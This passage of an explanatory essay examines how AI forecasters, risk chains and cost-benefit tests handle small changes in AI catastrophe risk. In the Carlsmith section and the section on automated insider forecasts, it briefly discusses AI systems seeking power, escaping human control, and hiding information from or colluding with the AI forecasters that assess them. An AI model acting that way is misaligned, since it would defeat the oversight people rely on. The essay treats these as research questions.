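| By 2030 | 0.47% | 1.1% |
| By 2050 | 6% | 8.5% |
| By 2100 | 12.3% | 19% |

AIRO also covers AI-enabled human disempowerment and the cumulative harm from cyber incidents, misaligned AI and epidemics caused by people. The thresholds for cumulative harm include illness and economic damage as well as deaths. For example, one threshold is 100,000 deaths or $220 billion in damages.

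The four models' forecasts of an AI catastrophe by 2050 ranged from 1.5% (Opus 5) to 7.5% (GPT-6 Astra), with a median of 6%. The median of four numbers is the average of the middle two, so the other two forecasts were both between 4.5% and 7.5%. Three models roughly agreed, and one was far lower. All four models come from two companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between four independent forecasters would be.

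The median can also change when FRI replaces a model. If the middle two forecasts were 5.5% and 6.5%, and a new model at 7% replaced Opus 5, the median would rise from 6% to 6.75% without any news about the risk. Anyone using AIRO to track the effect of a law would have to keep the models fixed and give both versions of the question the same reading material, because separate web searches can turn up different articles.

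AIRO includes conditional forecasts. Each model predicts the top score on the capabilities index six months ahead, then forecasts the risks again assuming progress is faster or slower than predicted. When the models assumed a score at the 75th percentile of their own predictions, their forecast of an AI catastrophe by 2030 rose by a factor of 1.42. This would raise the headline figure from 0.47% to about 0.67%, an increase of a fifth of a percentage point. The white paper published with the dashboard also presents preliminary forecasts conditional on policy scenarios.

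### The dispute over parity with superforecasters

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) justifies using AI forecasts partly by the models' record on ForecastBench, its benchmark for comparing AI systems with superforecasters. Half of the questions come from data series such as share prices, and half from prediction markets and forecasting sites. FRI's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, published in July 2026, reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best system, from the company Cassi AI, also ranked above the superforecasters' median on the market questions, which no system had done before.

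The AI systems described as "indistinguishable" from superforecasters could be equally accurate, or moderately more or less accurate. The tests gave p-values of 0.41 for Cassi's system and 0.14 to 0.16 for entries from xAI and Google DeepMind, so the data are compatible with any of these possibilities. FRI notes that it last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and that the comparison relies on a statistical extrapolation, which becomes less reliable over time.

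In *Not So Fast*, Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, mainly objects that FRI compared constantly improving systems with people who had forecast once, in July 2024, largely alone and with little chance to update. Superforecasters normally work in teams and revise their numbers. The company also points to an earlier finding that forecasts by one model, GPT-4.5, had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices it had been shown, so a system could do well by copying the market.

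In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) calculated how well a forecaster would score on ForecastBench by copying market prices. Participants see each market's price from ten days before their forecasts are due. Submitting that price unchanged scores 70.9, on a scale where always answering 50% scores 50. The superforecasters scored 4.7 points higher than this and Cassi's system 5.7 points higher, but 204 of the 273 leaderboard entries did no better than copying the price. FRI's own baseline models scored 68.1 with the price and 51.5 without it.

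In a stricter test, 442 of 527 entries were significantly less accurate than the market, and none was demonstrably more accurate once Dominus corrected for the number of tests. The article describes this as a comparison with the price participants saw, but the entries were scored against the price on the due date, which is more recent and more accurate, so the test is somewhat unfair to the entrants. *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (Vaticinus Research, 2026) reached a similar conclusion about the leading models and found that superforecasters added far more information.

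A live contest avoids the problem of old human scores. Metaculus regularly sets a team of its professional forecasters against a team of the ten best bots. The professionals won by about 20 points per question in the second quarter of 2025. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that they won by 0.26 points in summer 2026, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.935). Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026), who doubted a year earlier that models could compete with the best human forecasters, now thinks they are close. De Neufville discloses working with an AI forecasting company.

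The live results are the better evidence, and they suggest that the best AI systems now forecast short-run events about as well as very good human forecasters. This is only weak evidence that they can detect a policy effect of one percentage point, because two forecasters can score equally on any existing benchmark and still disagree by several points about a particular risk.

### Echoes of published estimates

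Human extinction has no reliable market price, but models may have seen the many published surveys and interviews in training, or can find them online. Kauk found that 18% of the models' explanations mentioned surveys, experts, researchers or forecasters, and concluded that the models' answers are unlikely to be independent judgments.

The models' answers also vary much less than people's. The middle 90% of the models' answers ran from 3.5% to 15.8%, while the middle 90% of AI researchers' answers to the same question ran from 0% to 70%. Newer models' answers were closer together than older models' answers. If the models have averaged what people wrote, the narrow range reflects how similar their training was and is little evidence of how certain the risk is. Asking twenty models instead of four would then add almost no information.

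Copying published estimates doesn't fully explain the models' answers. More expensive models, which tend to be more capable, gave higher risks. The estimate for a typical model rose from 7% at the lowest prices to 13.2% at the highest. AIRO's 6% for 2050 is also three times the 2% that FRI's expert panel had given a few months earlier. Kauk suggests training models without the published estimates to see whether their answers persist. Until somebody does this, we can't treat the models' answers as independent of the surveys.

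AI models have fewer published forecasts to copy when they estimate the effect of a policy. Hundreds of people have published a probability of AI catastrophe, but very few have published one for a world with a specific treaty, so a model has to estimate most of the difference some other way. This doesn't show that its reasoning is sound.

### Forecasts of extreme outcomes

FRI researchers have also found a kind of forecast that gets worse as models improve. In *Is Capability a Liability?* (2026), Merrill, Lee and Karger asked models for ranges instead of single probabilities. For example, a model forecasting the wealth of an empire in a strategy game had to give five values, the highest of which the outcome had, by its own estimate, only a 10% chance of exceeding. The researchers scored these forecasts with a rule equivalent to applying the Brier score at every possible threshold and adding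 up the results.

For the nearest game turns, more capable models did better, with a rank correlation of 0.67 between capability and accuracy. For the most distant turns the correlation was −0.42, so more capable models tended to do worse. They recognised rapid growth and projected it further ahead. This raised the top of their forecast range but hardly changed the bottom, so their accuracy suffered when a war or a collapse ended the growth.

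Merrill and colleagues tried to isolate the cause by generating artificial epidemics that grew exponentially until an intervention stopped them. The correlation was again negative, at −0.62. It was positive, at 0.61, when the series grew in a straight line before a similar drop. The combination of accelerating growth and a possible break therefore seems to mislead capable models. Real data on COVID-19, house prices and hyperinflation showed the same pattern, though the researchers had chosen those episodes because the trend broke. They also tested 1,339 measles seasons without selecting for severity, and the correlation fell from 0.64 for forecasts two weeks ahead to −0.41 for forecasts twenty weeks ahead. The correlation did not reverse for influenza, which grows less explosively.

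Telling the models the subject of the data helped only sometimes. A sentence saying that the measles data concerned a communicable disease removed most of the reversal at twenty weeks, but naming the subject made no difference for hyperinflation. In one Brazilian case, Opus 4.6 wrote that a currency reform could stabilise prices but still extrapolated the trend, and its median forecasts were about seven million times too high.

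More capable models were more accurate on yes-or-no questions about the same game worlds. Each such question tests a single threshold, which usually can't show how far the top of a range overshoots, so benchmarks that use only these questions would miss the failure. FRI planned to add questions about ranges to ForecastBench in autumn 2026.

An AI catastrophe is a yes-or-no event, so these results don't show that AIRO's 6% is too high. But forecasts of it depend on how AI capabilities will grow, a steep trend that might not continue. A model that extends such trends too readily would overstate the risk. More expensive models give higher estimates, which is equally consistent with this error and with those models being right. Human forecasters made the opposite mistake when they underestimated progress on AI benchmarks.

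There is little evidence on how well calibrated AI forecasting systems are below 5%. About half of ForecastBench's market questions have prices within five points of 0 or 100%, but a system can look well calibrated on those by copying the market price. In the cancer trials, one model, DeepSeek, answered exactly 0 or 100% for 85% of trials and scored worse than it would have by forecasting the average completion rate for every trial. A correction fitted to past results fixed most of the problem.

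A proper test is feasible with AI models because fatigue doesn't limit how many questions they can answer, and software can generate the thousand or so needed to distinguish a 1% probability from a 2% one. The questions could be about unlikely movements in prices, temperatures or case counts, though keeping their outcomes independent would be hard.

### Whether a model's probabilities fit together

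Researchers can detect some of a model's errors without waiting for outcomes by checking whether its probabilities contradict each other. If they do, someone can make a profit whatever happens by betting against them. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) introduced a measure based on this kind of guaranteed profit, called arbitrage.

*Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) applied this idea to 15 models. Each model answered 14 related questions about a share's return the next day, each in a separate session. In one case a model gave a 40% probability to a small fall and 38.33% to a small rise, but 81.67% to one or the other happening, when the sum is 78.33%. Betting on the fall and the rise separately, and against the two combined, guarantees a profit of about 1.1% of the money staked. That figure is also the size of the correction needed, because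 moving each of the three probabilities by 1.1 percentage points removes the contradiction.

Making the forecasts consistent required changing them by an average of 0.2 percentage points for GPT-OSS-120B, the most consistent model, and 20 points for Mistral Small 3.2, the least consistent. Accuracy varied far less across the 15 models, with Brier scores between 0.197 and 0.216, though the more consistent models also tended to be more accurate. Irrelevant details in the question could increase the inconsistency tenfold, which would be about two points for GPT-OSS-120B.

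This matters for paired worlds because describing a policy adds details to only one version of the question. Suppose a model's average answer is 2.1% without a treaty and 2.0% with it. If it puts the overall risk at 2.3% when the question doesn't mention the treaty, the three answers contradict each other, because the overall risk has to lie between the other two. AIRO's forecasts allow a similar check. Each model gives even odds that the index score will be above the model's own median forecast, so its risks for high and low scores should average to its overall risk.

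A forecaster can pass such checks and still forecast badly. Andrews and Sarkar point out that a forecaster who is certain that every share will rise by exactly 150% is perfectly coherent.

### What a repeatable gap measures

With enough runs, a researcher can establish that the gap between 2.1% and 2.0% is a stable feature of the model, but the gap could still have the wrong cause. The model may give a lower probability whenever a question mentions a safety measure, as polite experts might, or it may reproduce what advocates of treaties have written. Researchers can easily test the first possibility by asking about a policy that couldn't matter, such as a new logo, because they can run the model on that question as many times as on the real one.

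Simulated worlds could test whether the gaps between a model's forecasts are accurate. Researchers could take the strategy game that Merrill and colleagues used and rerun it thousands of times from the same turn, with and without a rule change. They could then compare the difference in how often an empire collapses with the difference the model forecast. Skill at predicting the effects of a game's rules might not carry over to real treaties, though.

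Some uses of AI forecasts don't need such precision. In *Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts*, Abaluck (2026) proposes that a public agency run several AI forecasters with access to the code and research notes of every leading AI company. A high enough forecast of disaster would trigger a pause in development. Abaluck suggests a 10% chance of extinction within a year as an example of a clearly unacceptable level. That is a thousand times AIRO's current 0.01% for a less severe AI catastrophe over the same period.

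AI forecasters would first have to show that they are accurate on more frequent events, such as model release dates and biosecurity failures short of disaster. The AI systems they assess might also hide information from them or collude with them, a problem that human panels don't face. Abaluck would use AI forecasters only to signal that some action is needed, because a forecast of the risk doesn't show which regulation would lower it, and a regulation's effect depends heavily on its details.

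## Calculating small differences from risk models

To calculate how much a second backup pump lowers the chance of a reactor accident, safety engineers break the accident into steps, estimate the probability of each, and multiply them together, with and without the pump. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) traces the method to a 1975 US government study of nuclear reactors. If the method worked for AI, nobody would have to judge directly whether a treaty lowers the risk of extinction from 10% to 9.9%.

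### Carlsmith's chain

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021), written at the funder Open Philanthropy, estimates the chance that AI systems permanently take power from humanity by 2070. The argument has six steps, and the probability given for each one assumes that the earlier steps have happened.

| Step | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that make plans, understand power and beat the best humans at tasks that bring power | 65% | 65% |
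| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| It is much harder to build systems that won't seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that will but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
| Some deployed systems seek power and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

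Carlsmith rounded the result to 5% and considered adding a percentage point or two for catastrophes that don't fit all six steps, but wrote that "small differences are in the noise anyway". Multiplying low and high estimates for the steps gave results from about 1% to about 40%. Carlsmith's central estimate varied between 1% and 10% depending on mood and on which considerations came to mind. In May 2022 Carlsmith raised the overall estimate to more than 10%.

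### How errors multiply, and when they cancel

Suppose each of the six probabilities could easily be too high or too low by a factor of 1.5, and the errors are independent. Some of them will cancel, so the typical error in the product is smaller than 1.5⁶, which is 11.4. On a logarithmic scale, independent errors combine by the square root of their number:

typical error factor = exp(√6 × ln 1.5) ≈ 2.7

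Carlsmith's 5.1% would then represent a range from about 1.9% to 13.9%. This calculation is rough, since a step with a 95% probability can't be 1.5 times more likely. It also understates the uncertainty, because someone who is too pessimistic about one step is probably too pessimistic about others. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the error factor rises from 2.7 to 6.4.

Now suppose a research programme makes safe systems slightly easier to build, which lowers the third step from 0.40 to 0.396. Call the product of the other five steps a. The new risk divided by the old one is

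(a × 0.396) / (a × 0.40) = 0.99

The relative reduction is 1% for any value of a. The absolute reduction is 0.051 percentage points using Carlsmith's numbers, with a range of about 0.02 to 0.14 given the error factor of 2.7. To cut the risk by one percentage point, the programme would have to lower the probability of the third step to 0.32.

Someone still has to estimate that the step's probability is 0.396 rather than 0.40. By the formula for comparing two forecasters, telling 39.6% from 40% would take about 160,000 outcomes. That is about a twelfth of the two million needed to tell a final risk of 5.09% from 5.14%, but still far too many to wait for. The method helps most when researchers can experiment on the step itself. For example, a company could run a simulated cyberattack thousands of times with and without a new defence. Nobody can run a comparable experiment on Carlsmith's third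 step.

### What the cancellation requires

The other five steps cancel only if the policy doesn't change them. Suppose the research programme also reassures developers, who then deploy systems they would otherwise have held back, and this raises the fourth step from 65% to 66%. The total risk then goes up by about 0.5%. A rise to 65.7% would offset the benefit, and no forecaster can tell 65.7% from 65%.

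The chain must also include every route to catastrophe. Carlsmith describes the 5% as a lower bound, because AI systems without all the listed abilities might also seek power, or developers might build dangerous systems out of curiosity, without any strong incentive. If those other routes bring the total risk to 10%, a policy that cuts the chain's risk by 1% cuts the total by only about 0.5%. The reduction is still 0.051 percentage points, as long as the policy doesn't raise the risk from the other routes. Missing routes therefore affect the relative reduction but not the reduction in percentage points, whereas errors in the chain's other steps do the reverse.

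Risk is harder to estimate when the steps in a model depend on each other. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal recalls that in 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination. Silver had counted six stages and given Trump a 50% chance of surviving each. In titotal's view, Silver's most likely mistake was ignoring the correlation between stages. For example, a candidate might be equally likely to be strong, with a 90% chance of surviving each stage, or weak, with a 10% chance. The chance of surviving the first stage is then 50%, and multiplying six 50% chances gives 1.6%. But a candidate who survives the first stage is probably strong, so the chance of surviving the second is 82%, and the true chance of surviving all six is about 27%.

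Carlsmith's probabilities are conditional on the earlier steps, which is the right way to avoid this error. But Carlsmith warns that people find it hard to fully imagine that the earlier steps have come true. As a check, Carlsmith rewrote the argument with three steps, at 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. This is weak reassurance, because Carlsmith chose both sets of numbers and admitted to being used to the longer version.

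Dependence between the steps can also mean that a 1% cut in one step's probability doesn't cut the total risk by 1%. Suppose safe AI is equally likely to be easy or hard to build. The third step has a probability of 10% in the easy world and 70% in the hard one, so its average is 40%. If the rest of the chain has a probability of 2% in the easy world and 20% in the hard one, the average risk is 7.1%. A programme that lowers the third step from 10% to 9.2% in the easy world, and does nothing in the hard one, cuts that step's average by 1%, to 39.6%. But it removes only about 0.1% of the total risk, because nearly all the risk is in the hard world. Lowering the third step from 70% to 69.2% in the hard world instead would remove about 1.1%.

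### Average risk and typical risk

Multiplying several uncertain numbers tends to produce a lognormal distribution, in which a few values lie far above the rest and raise the mean above the median. If Carlsmith's 5.1% is the median of such a distribution and the typical error is a factor of 2.7, the mean is 8.4%.

Bates wrote *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, an essay based on this effect, for a contest on AI risk forecasts held by the Future Fund, a philanthropy. Bates searched for published models that gave a probability for every step and found only Carlsmith's, along with ten reviews that put different numbers into it. Bates then asked 42 people interested in AI risk, 14 of whom described themselves as at least marginally expert, to give probabilities for a similar chain of steps that assumes artificial general intelligence already exists. Multiplying the group's average for each step gave a risk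 of 18.7%. The same people gave an average of 23.2% when asked for the risk directly.

Bates then used a spreadsheet to generate 5,000 artificial forecasts, each time picking one respondent's answer at random for every one of the six steps and multiplying the answers. Just over half of the forecasts were below 3%, and about 5% were at 50% or higher. The geometric mean of odds across all 5,000 was 1.6%, which Bates offered as the best estimate of the risk.

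The typical forecast is so low because one small probability makes the whole product small, and no high probability can raise it again. Four steps at 60% and one at 10% multiply to 1.3%, and adding a sixth step at 100% doesn't change the result. Bates concluded that the risk is more likely than not to be under 3%.

Readers of the essay accepted the arithmetic but not the 1.6%. If one simulated world in twenty has a risk of at least 50%, those worlds alone contribute 2.5 percentage points to the overall probability. The ordinary mean of the simulated risks, which is the right number for a bet, was about 9.7%. When steps are independent, the mean of the product equals the product of the means, however uncertain each step is. Uncertainty of this kind therefore makes the typical world safer without lowering the average risk at all. (The earlier figure of 18.7% was higher because Bates had summarised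 each step by its geometric mean of odds, which gives more weight to answers near 100%.)

Bates replied that no single summary captures what matters, since low-risk and high-risk worlds call for different strategies. That is a good reason to find out which world we live in, but it doesn't help a funder who has to choose now. For that funder, a 1% relative reduction in risk is worth 0.097 percentage points using the mean but only 0.016 using the geometric mean.

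Combining answers from different people is also questionable. Bates calls the method "incredibly brittle" when steps are correlated. If some respondents are pessimistic about every step, drawing each answer from a different person separates the answers that together would have given a high total risk. A few extreme optimists can also lower a large share of the combined forecasts. When Bates dropped extreme answers, the geometric mean rose to about 7%.

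Other readers objected to the structure of Carlsmith's model, in which catastrophe requires six things to go wrong. Some people who worry about AI think instead that survival requires many things to go right. If we put the same survey answers into a chain of six requirements for survival, the typical chance of surviving would be 1.6%. The choice of structure affects the estimate far more than any individual number does, and a survey about the steps of one structure can't show which structure is right.

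### The chance that the calculation is wrong

A calculated probability holds only if the argument behind it is sound, and no argument can fully allow for its own mistakes. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, express this with a standard rule of probability. Let X be the catastrophe and A the event that the argument is sound:

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

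Suppose a model gives a risk of one in a million, but there is a 1% chance that the model is flawed, in which case the risk is 1%. The case where the model is sound adds about 0.000001 to the total risk, and the case where it is flawed adds 0.01 × 0.01, or 0.0001. The total is about one in ten thousand, which is about a hundred times the model's figure, and about 99% of it comes from the possible flaw.

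A policy that halves the risk in this model reduces total risk by only about 0.5%, unless it also helps when the model is wrong. Checking the model might be a better use of the money. If a second team can lower the chance of a flaw from 1% to 0.5%, our estimate of the risk falls by nearly half because we know more, though the actual danger hasn't changed.

A 1% chance of a serious flaw is not especially pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of papers if every paper received as much scrutiny as those in leading journals, and retractions are only a lower bound on serious errors. Hospital staff get drug doses wrong about 1 to 2% of the time, and one check of papers in *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* found errors in about 11% of the statistical results.

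A risk estimate can be wrong even if the arithmetic is sound, because the model may leave something out. Before the Castle Bravo nuclear test in 1954, physicists predicted an explosion of 4 to 8 megatons. They had overlooked the contribution of one form of lithium, and the bomb yielded 15. Experts also missed a gap in the safety case for a particle collider at Brookhaven in the United States. One analysis put the chance of producing matter that could destroy the Earth below two in a billion per year, relying partly on the fact that the Earth and the stars have survived natural collisions of the same kind. But nobody could have observed a world in which the Earth had not survived, so the Earth's survival is weaker evidence than it looks. The collider had been running for five years before two researchers pointed this out. Their corrected estimate of the risk was even lower.

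A flaw in a calculation could mean that the true risk is higher or lower. A calculated risk of one in a billion has almost no room to fall, so correcting a flaw nearly always raises it. For a risk of 10%, the correction could go either way and will usually matter less. Independent arguments for the same conclusion help in both cases, since all of them would have to fail at once. Physicists who studied whether another collider could create dangerous black holes gave three such arguments. First, the black holes should evaporate. Second, any that didn't should keep their electric charge, and in that case the ones from natural collisions would be just as dangerous as the collider's, yet the Earth has survived them. Third, even if the black holes neither evaporated nor kept their charge, the survival of certain dense stars would rule out a fast-growing one.

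Most estimates of AI risk are too high for the formula to change them a hundredfold. If Carlsmith's chain has a 30% chance of being badly wrong, and the risk is 10% in that case, the total rises from 5.1% to 6.6%. But the formula also applies to the effects of policies, and small effects are more sensitive to errors in the chain. The research programme that removes 0.051 percentage points of risk when the chain is right has an expected benefit of 0.036 points if it has no effect when the chain is wrong. If it instead increases the risk by more than 0.12 points when the chain is wrong, it does more harm than good on average.

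### Models with data in them

The most detailed quantitative models of AI risk concern crime, for which there are at least some records. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) presents nine models, covering attacks from simple phishing to espionage by the most capable states. Each model multiplies the number of attackers, the number of attacks each one launches per year, the chance that an attack succeeds and the damage a successful attack does. The chance of success is calculated by multiplying the chances of completing each of several steps, such as getting into a network and avoiding detection.

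The researchers estimated the baseline, in which attackers make little or no use of AI, from threat reports, past cases and specialist reviews. To estimate what AI adds, they asked how each factor would change if attackers had an AI system that could solve hacking tasks of a given difficulty from two public benchmarks. Nine cybersecurity experts gave about 50 estimates each for one of the nine risk models, which covers ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized companies. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave estimates for all nine models in the roles of five invented experts. A computer then drew thousands of random values from the resulting ranges and multiplied them.

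The ransomware model has estimates from both Claude and human experts. Claude's probabilities were within 6% of the experts' on average, but its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. Multiplying two factors that are each 70% too low gives a product about eleven times too low, and some of the estimated increases in total risk did differ by more than a factor of ten. The human experts' results were also very skewed. A few extreme outcomes pulled the mean so high that more than three quarters of the simulated outcomes fell below it.

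The AI systems of late 2025 raised the expected damage in seven of the nine models and lowered it in the other two. Claude's explanations suggested that unreliable AI tools would get in the way of skilled attackers, but Murray and colleagues found a second cause. Claude often gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline, which left out rare, very damaging attacks. Suppose an attack without AI does $1 million of damage nine times in ten and $50 million otherwise, for an average of $5.9 million. If an estimator gives a range of $1 million to $2 million for an attack with AI, the average drops by about three quarters, even though the usual attack does more damage. Errors cancel in a comparison only when both estimates treat uncertainty the same way.

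Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions at this stage. They published the numbers so that experts can find which factor they disagree about, which is hard with a phrase like "significant risk". Their companion paper, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), describes the field as "still in its infancy".

The same method can give very different answers even for risks that don't involve AI. *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood* (Beard, Rowe and Fox, 2020) describes two estimates of the risk that experiments on influenza viruses start a pandemic. Both came from the same simple model, which multiplies the chance of a laboratory infection by the chance that it escapes, but they differed by a factor of more than ten million.

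Jackson and colleagues, who drew on a workshop with 22 experts, sort the data for AI risk models into experiments, historical records and expert judgment. Benchmarks measure whether an AI system can do something, but not how often criminals will use it or with what result. Incident records seldom include whether attackers used AI, and as AI spreads there will be fewer attacks without it to compare against. Experts can estimate what is missing, but they need experimental and historical data to judge well.

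Most current models also assume that their factors are independent. Jackson and colleagues consider this rarely justified, since an AI system that is good at writing malware is probably good at hiding it too. Modelling the dependence is laborious because the number of pairs that might be correlated grows quickly, from 10 with five factors to 45 with ten. Workshop participants thought many of the models amount to lower bounds on the risk, because they cover only some of the ways things could go wrong. Nobody can test the models for catastrophes against outcomes the way insurers test flood models.

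Even so, Jackson and colleagues think such models can help people choose between policies. Two models might disagree widely about the yearly damage and still rank three defences in the same order, much as experts and superforecasters largely agreed on the ranking of nuclear policies. If the ranking stays the same when researchers vary the doubtful inputs, it is more trustworthy than any of the damage estimates. Different models can overlook the same factor, though, so their agreement is most convincing when their assumptions differ.

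### A low estimate from methods that might miss a high risk

In October 2026 the evaluator METR published a review of a risk report in which Anthropic judged the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models to be low. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because the models' abilities were still limited. But METR was not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk.

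A finding of low risk is weaker evidence the more often the method would give the same result when the risk is high. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the risk is 5% and an 80% chance that it is 0.1%. An assessment always reports "low" when the risk is low, but also does so 60% of the time when it is high. After such a report, the chance that the risk is high falls only from 20% to 13%. The overall risk is then about 0.74%, more than seven times the figure for the low-risk case, and nearly nine tenths of it comes from the possibility that the assessment missed a high risk. In this invented example, a policy that improves detection could easily matter more than one that slightly reduces the risk already recognized.

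*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) scored published experiments that tested whether AI systems have the properties that could let them escape human control. The experiments gave only weak support for loss-of-control scenarios, which the review attributes to immature tests rather than low risk.

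## When a small difference should change a decision

A government deciding whether to adopt an AI policy doesn't need to know exactly how much the policy would cut the risk. It needs to know whether the cut is worth the cost. In a cost-benefit test, the policy passes if its effect is larger than the break-even effect:

break-even effect = cost of the policy / loss if the catastrophe happens

Suppose the policy costs $100 billion and the catastrophe would kill everyone. A low estimate of the loss counts only the 340 million people in the United States, at $10 million each. US agencies value a life at roughly that amount, which they infer from what people pay for small reductions in risk. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to avoid a 1-in-10,000 chance of death, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. The total loss is then $3.4 quadrillion, so the policy breaks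 even if it lowers the probability of catastrophe by about 0.003 percentage points.

| Effect on the risk | Expected American lives saved | Value | Worth $100 billion? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falls by 1 point | 3.4 million | $34 trillion | Yes |
| Falls by 0.5 points | 1.7 million | $17 trillion | Yes |
| Falls by 0.01 points | 34,000 | $340 billion | Yes |
| Falls by 0.001 points | 3,400 | $34 billion | No |
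| Rises by 0.001 points | −3,400 | −$34 billion | No |

Two advisers who estimate the effect at 1 point and 0.5 points have no reason to disagree about this policy, because both estimates are more than 150 times the break-even effect. They should find out whether the policy lowers the risk at all, and whether the effect is closer to 1 point or 0.001 points.

The same half-point difference would matter for a policy that cost $25 trillion, perhaps because it delayed valuable uses of AI. That policy breaks even at about 0.74 points, so it is worth its cost at 1 point but not at 0.5. Much smaller differences can matter for cheaper policies. If the $100 billion policy removes 1% of the risk, its benefit is about $129 billion at the median superforecaster's baseline of 0.38%. At a baseline of 0.25%, the benefit is about $85 billion, which is less than the policy costs.

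### Two estimates of what to spend

Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, apply this kind of test to a ten-year US programme against pandemics, nuclear war and AI disasters. They put its cost below $400 billion and expect it to cut the risk of a catastrophe that kills at least five billion people by at least 0.1 percentage points. That would save about 181,500 American lives in expectation. They value each life at $7 million, the bottom of the US Department of Transportation's range, and discount the benefit by 7% a year for a decade, which leaves a benefit of $646 billion.

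On these cautious assumptions, the programme breaks even if it lowers the risk by about 0.06 percentage points, so someone who expected a reduction of 0.05 points would reject it. The benefits are more than 20 times the cost if we use the department's main value of $11.8 million, a discount rate of 3% and a reduction of 0.5 points, which Shulman and Thornley think most likely. They support their figure of 0.1 points by asking readers to imagine a huge number of worlds that fit our evidence, and claiming that the programme would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them. The thought experiment makes the estimate easier to picture but gives no independent reason to believe it.

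A programme can also pass a cost-benefit test as a whole when some of its parts would fail. In Shulman and Thornley's programme, at most $10 billion goes to AI safety and governance, and most of the money goes to preventing pandemics. They can defend the pandemic spending without forecasting anything unprecedented. COVID-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, so cutting the yearly chance of a similar pandemic by 0.2 percentage points is worth $32 billion a year, more than the pandemic measures cost.

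*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) calculates the best amount to spend on AI risk alone. Under its main assumptions, AI has a 1% chance of killing everyone at the end of a decade. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and spending a full year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. The best amount is then 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. Jones also drew the assumptions at random 10 million times, and the best amount averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was zero in 33.1% of the runs, at least 1% of GDP in 65.1%, and between those amounts in only 1.8%.

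But the main recommendation fails the break-even test. Spending 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years comes to about 1.6 years of GDP, or $134,000 per American, but cutting the risk by a third of a percentage point is worth only about $33,000 to someone who values their life at $10 million. The March 2025 draft seems to measure the benefit in years of consumption and the cost in ten-year periods, which makes the spending look ten times cheaper than it is. With that corrected, the best amount to spend in the main case is zero, and spending is worthwhile only if the risk is above about 2.4%. A government would still spend heavily if it believed the median AI researcher's 5%, but would spend nothing if it believed the superforecasters.

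The two estimates assume very different things about how much risk reduction money can buy. At Shulman and Thornley's rate, spending $100 billion cuts risk by 0.025 points. In Jones's main case, the first $100 billion cuts it by about 0.0012 points. The break-even effect of 0.003 points lies between them. The comparison is loose because Shulman and Thornley's programme covers more than AI, and nobody has measured either rate. Still, a twentyfold gap like this matters far more to the decision than whether a policy's effect is 1 point or 0.5.

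### Choosing between policies on a fixed budget

Small differences matter when policies compete for the same money. Suppose a funder has $10 billion and can afford only one of two policies that each cost that much. One would cut the risk by 0.05 percentage points and the other by 0.04. Each policy's expected benefit is over a hundred times its cost, but choosing the worse one would mean 0.01 points less risk reduction, or 34,000 more expected American deaths, a loss worth $340 billion.

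If the funder's estimate of the difference has a typical error of 0.02 points, the funder will choose the better policy about 69% of the time. Research that halved the error would raise this to 84%. On average the improvement would be worth about $50 billion, five times the whole budget.

The funder may not need to know the baseline risk to make this choice. A policy that removes 6% of the risk is better than an equally expensive one that removes 5%, whether the baseline is 10% or 0.1%. If there are ten policies of equal cost and money for four, the funder only needs to take care in ranking the policies near the cutoff between fourth and fifth. Mistakenly swapping the first and second would not change which policies get funded.

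### The case against using extinction probabilities

Narayanan and Kapoor think governments shouldn't base policy on forecasts of human extinction from AI, though they don't object to researchers or companies making them. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they argue that a government that restricts people's freedom must be able to justify doing so to those who disagree. For example, if it bans the open release of AI models, it must explain why to the companies and users the ban harms. Citing a forecaster's 10% estimate isn't an adequate explanation unless the forecaster can say how they arrived at it.

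Insurers can base their estimates on past accidents. Astronomers have observed thousands of small asteroid impacts and can extrapolate to the frequency of large ones. They can also use physics and data from nuclear tests to estimate how big an impact would darken the sky long enough to ruin agriculture. Forecasters of AI extinction have neither comparable cases nor a reliable theory. Narayanan and Kapoor don't accept a good forecasting record on other questions as a substitute, partly because of their trillion-forecast thought experiment. A policymaker who relies on an estimate of 1% therefore can't explain why it isn't 0.01%. Because billions of lives are at stake, a cost-benefit analysis using that unexplained estimate can favor drastic measures.

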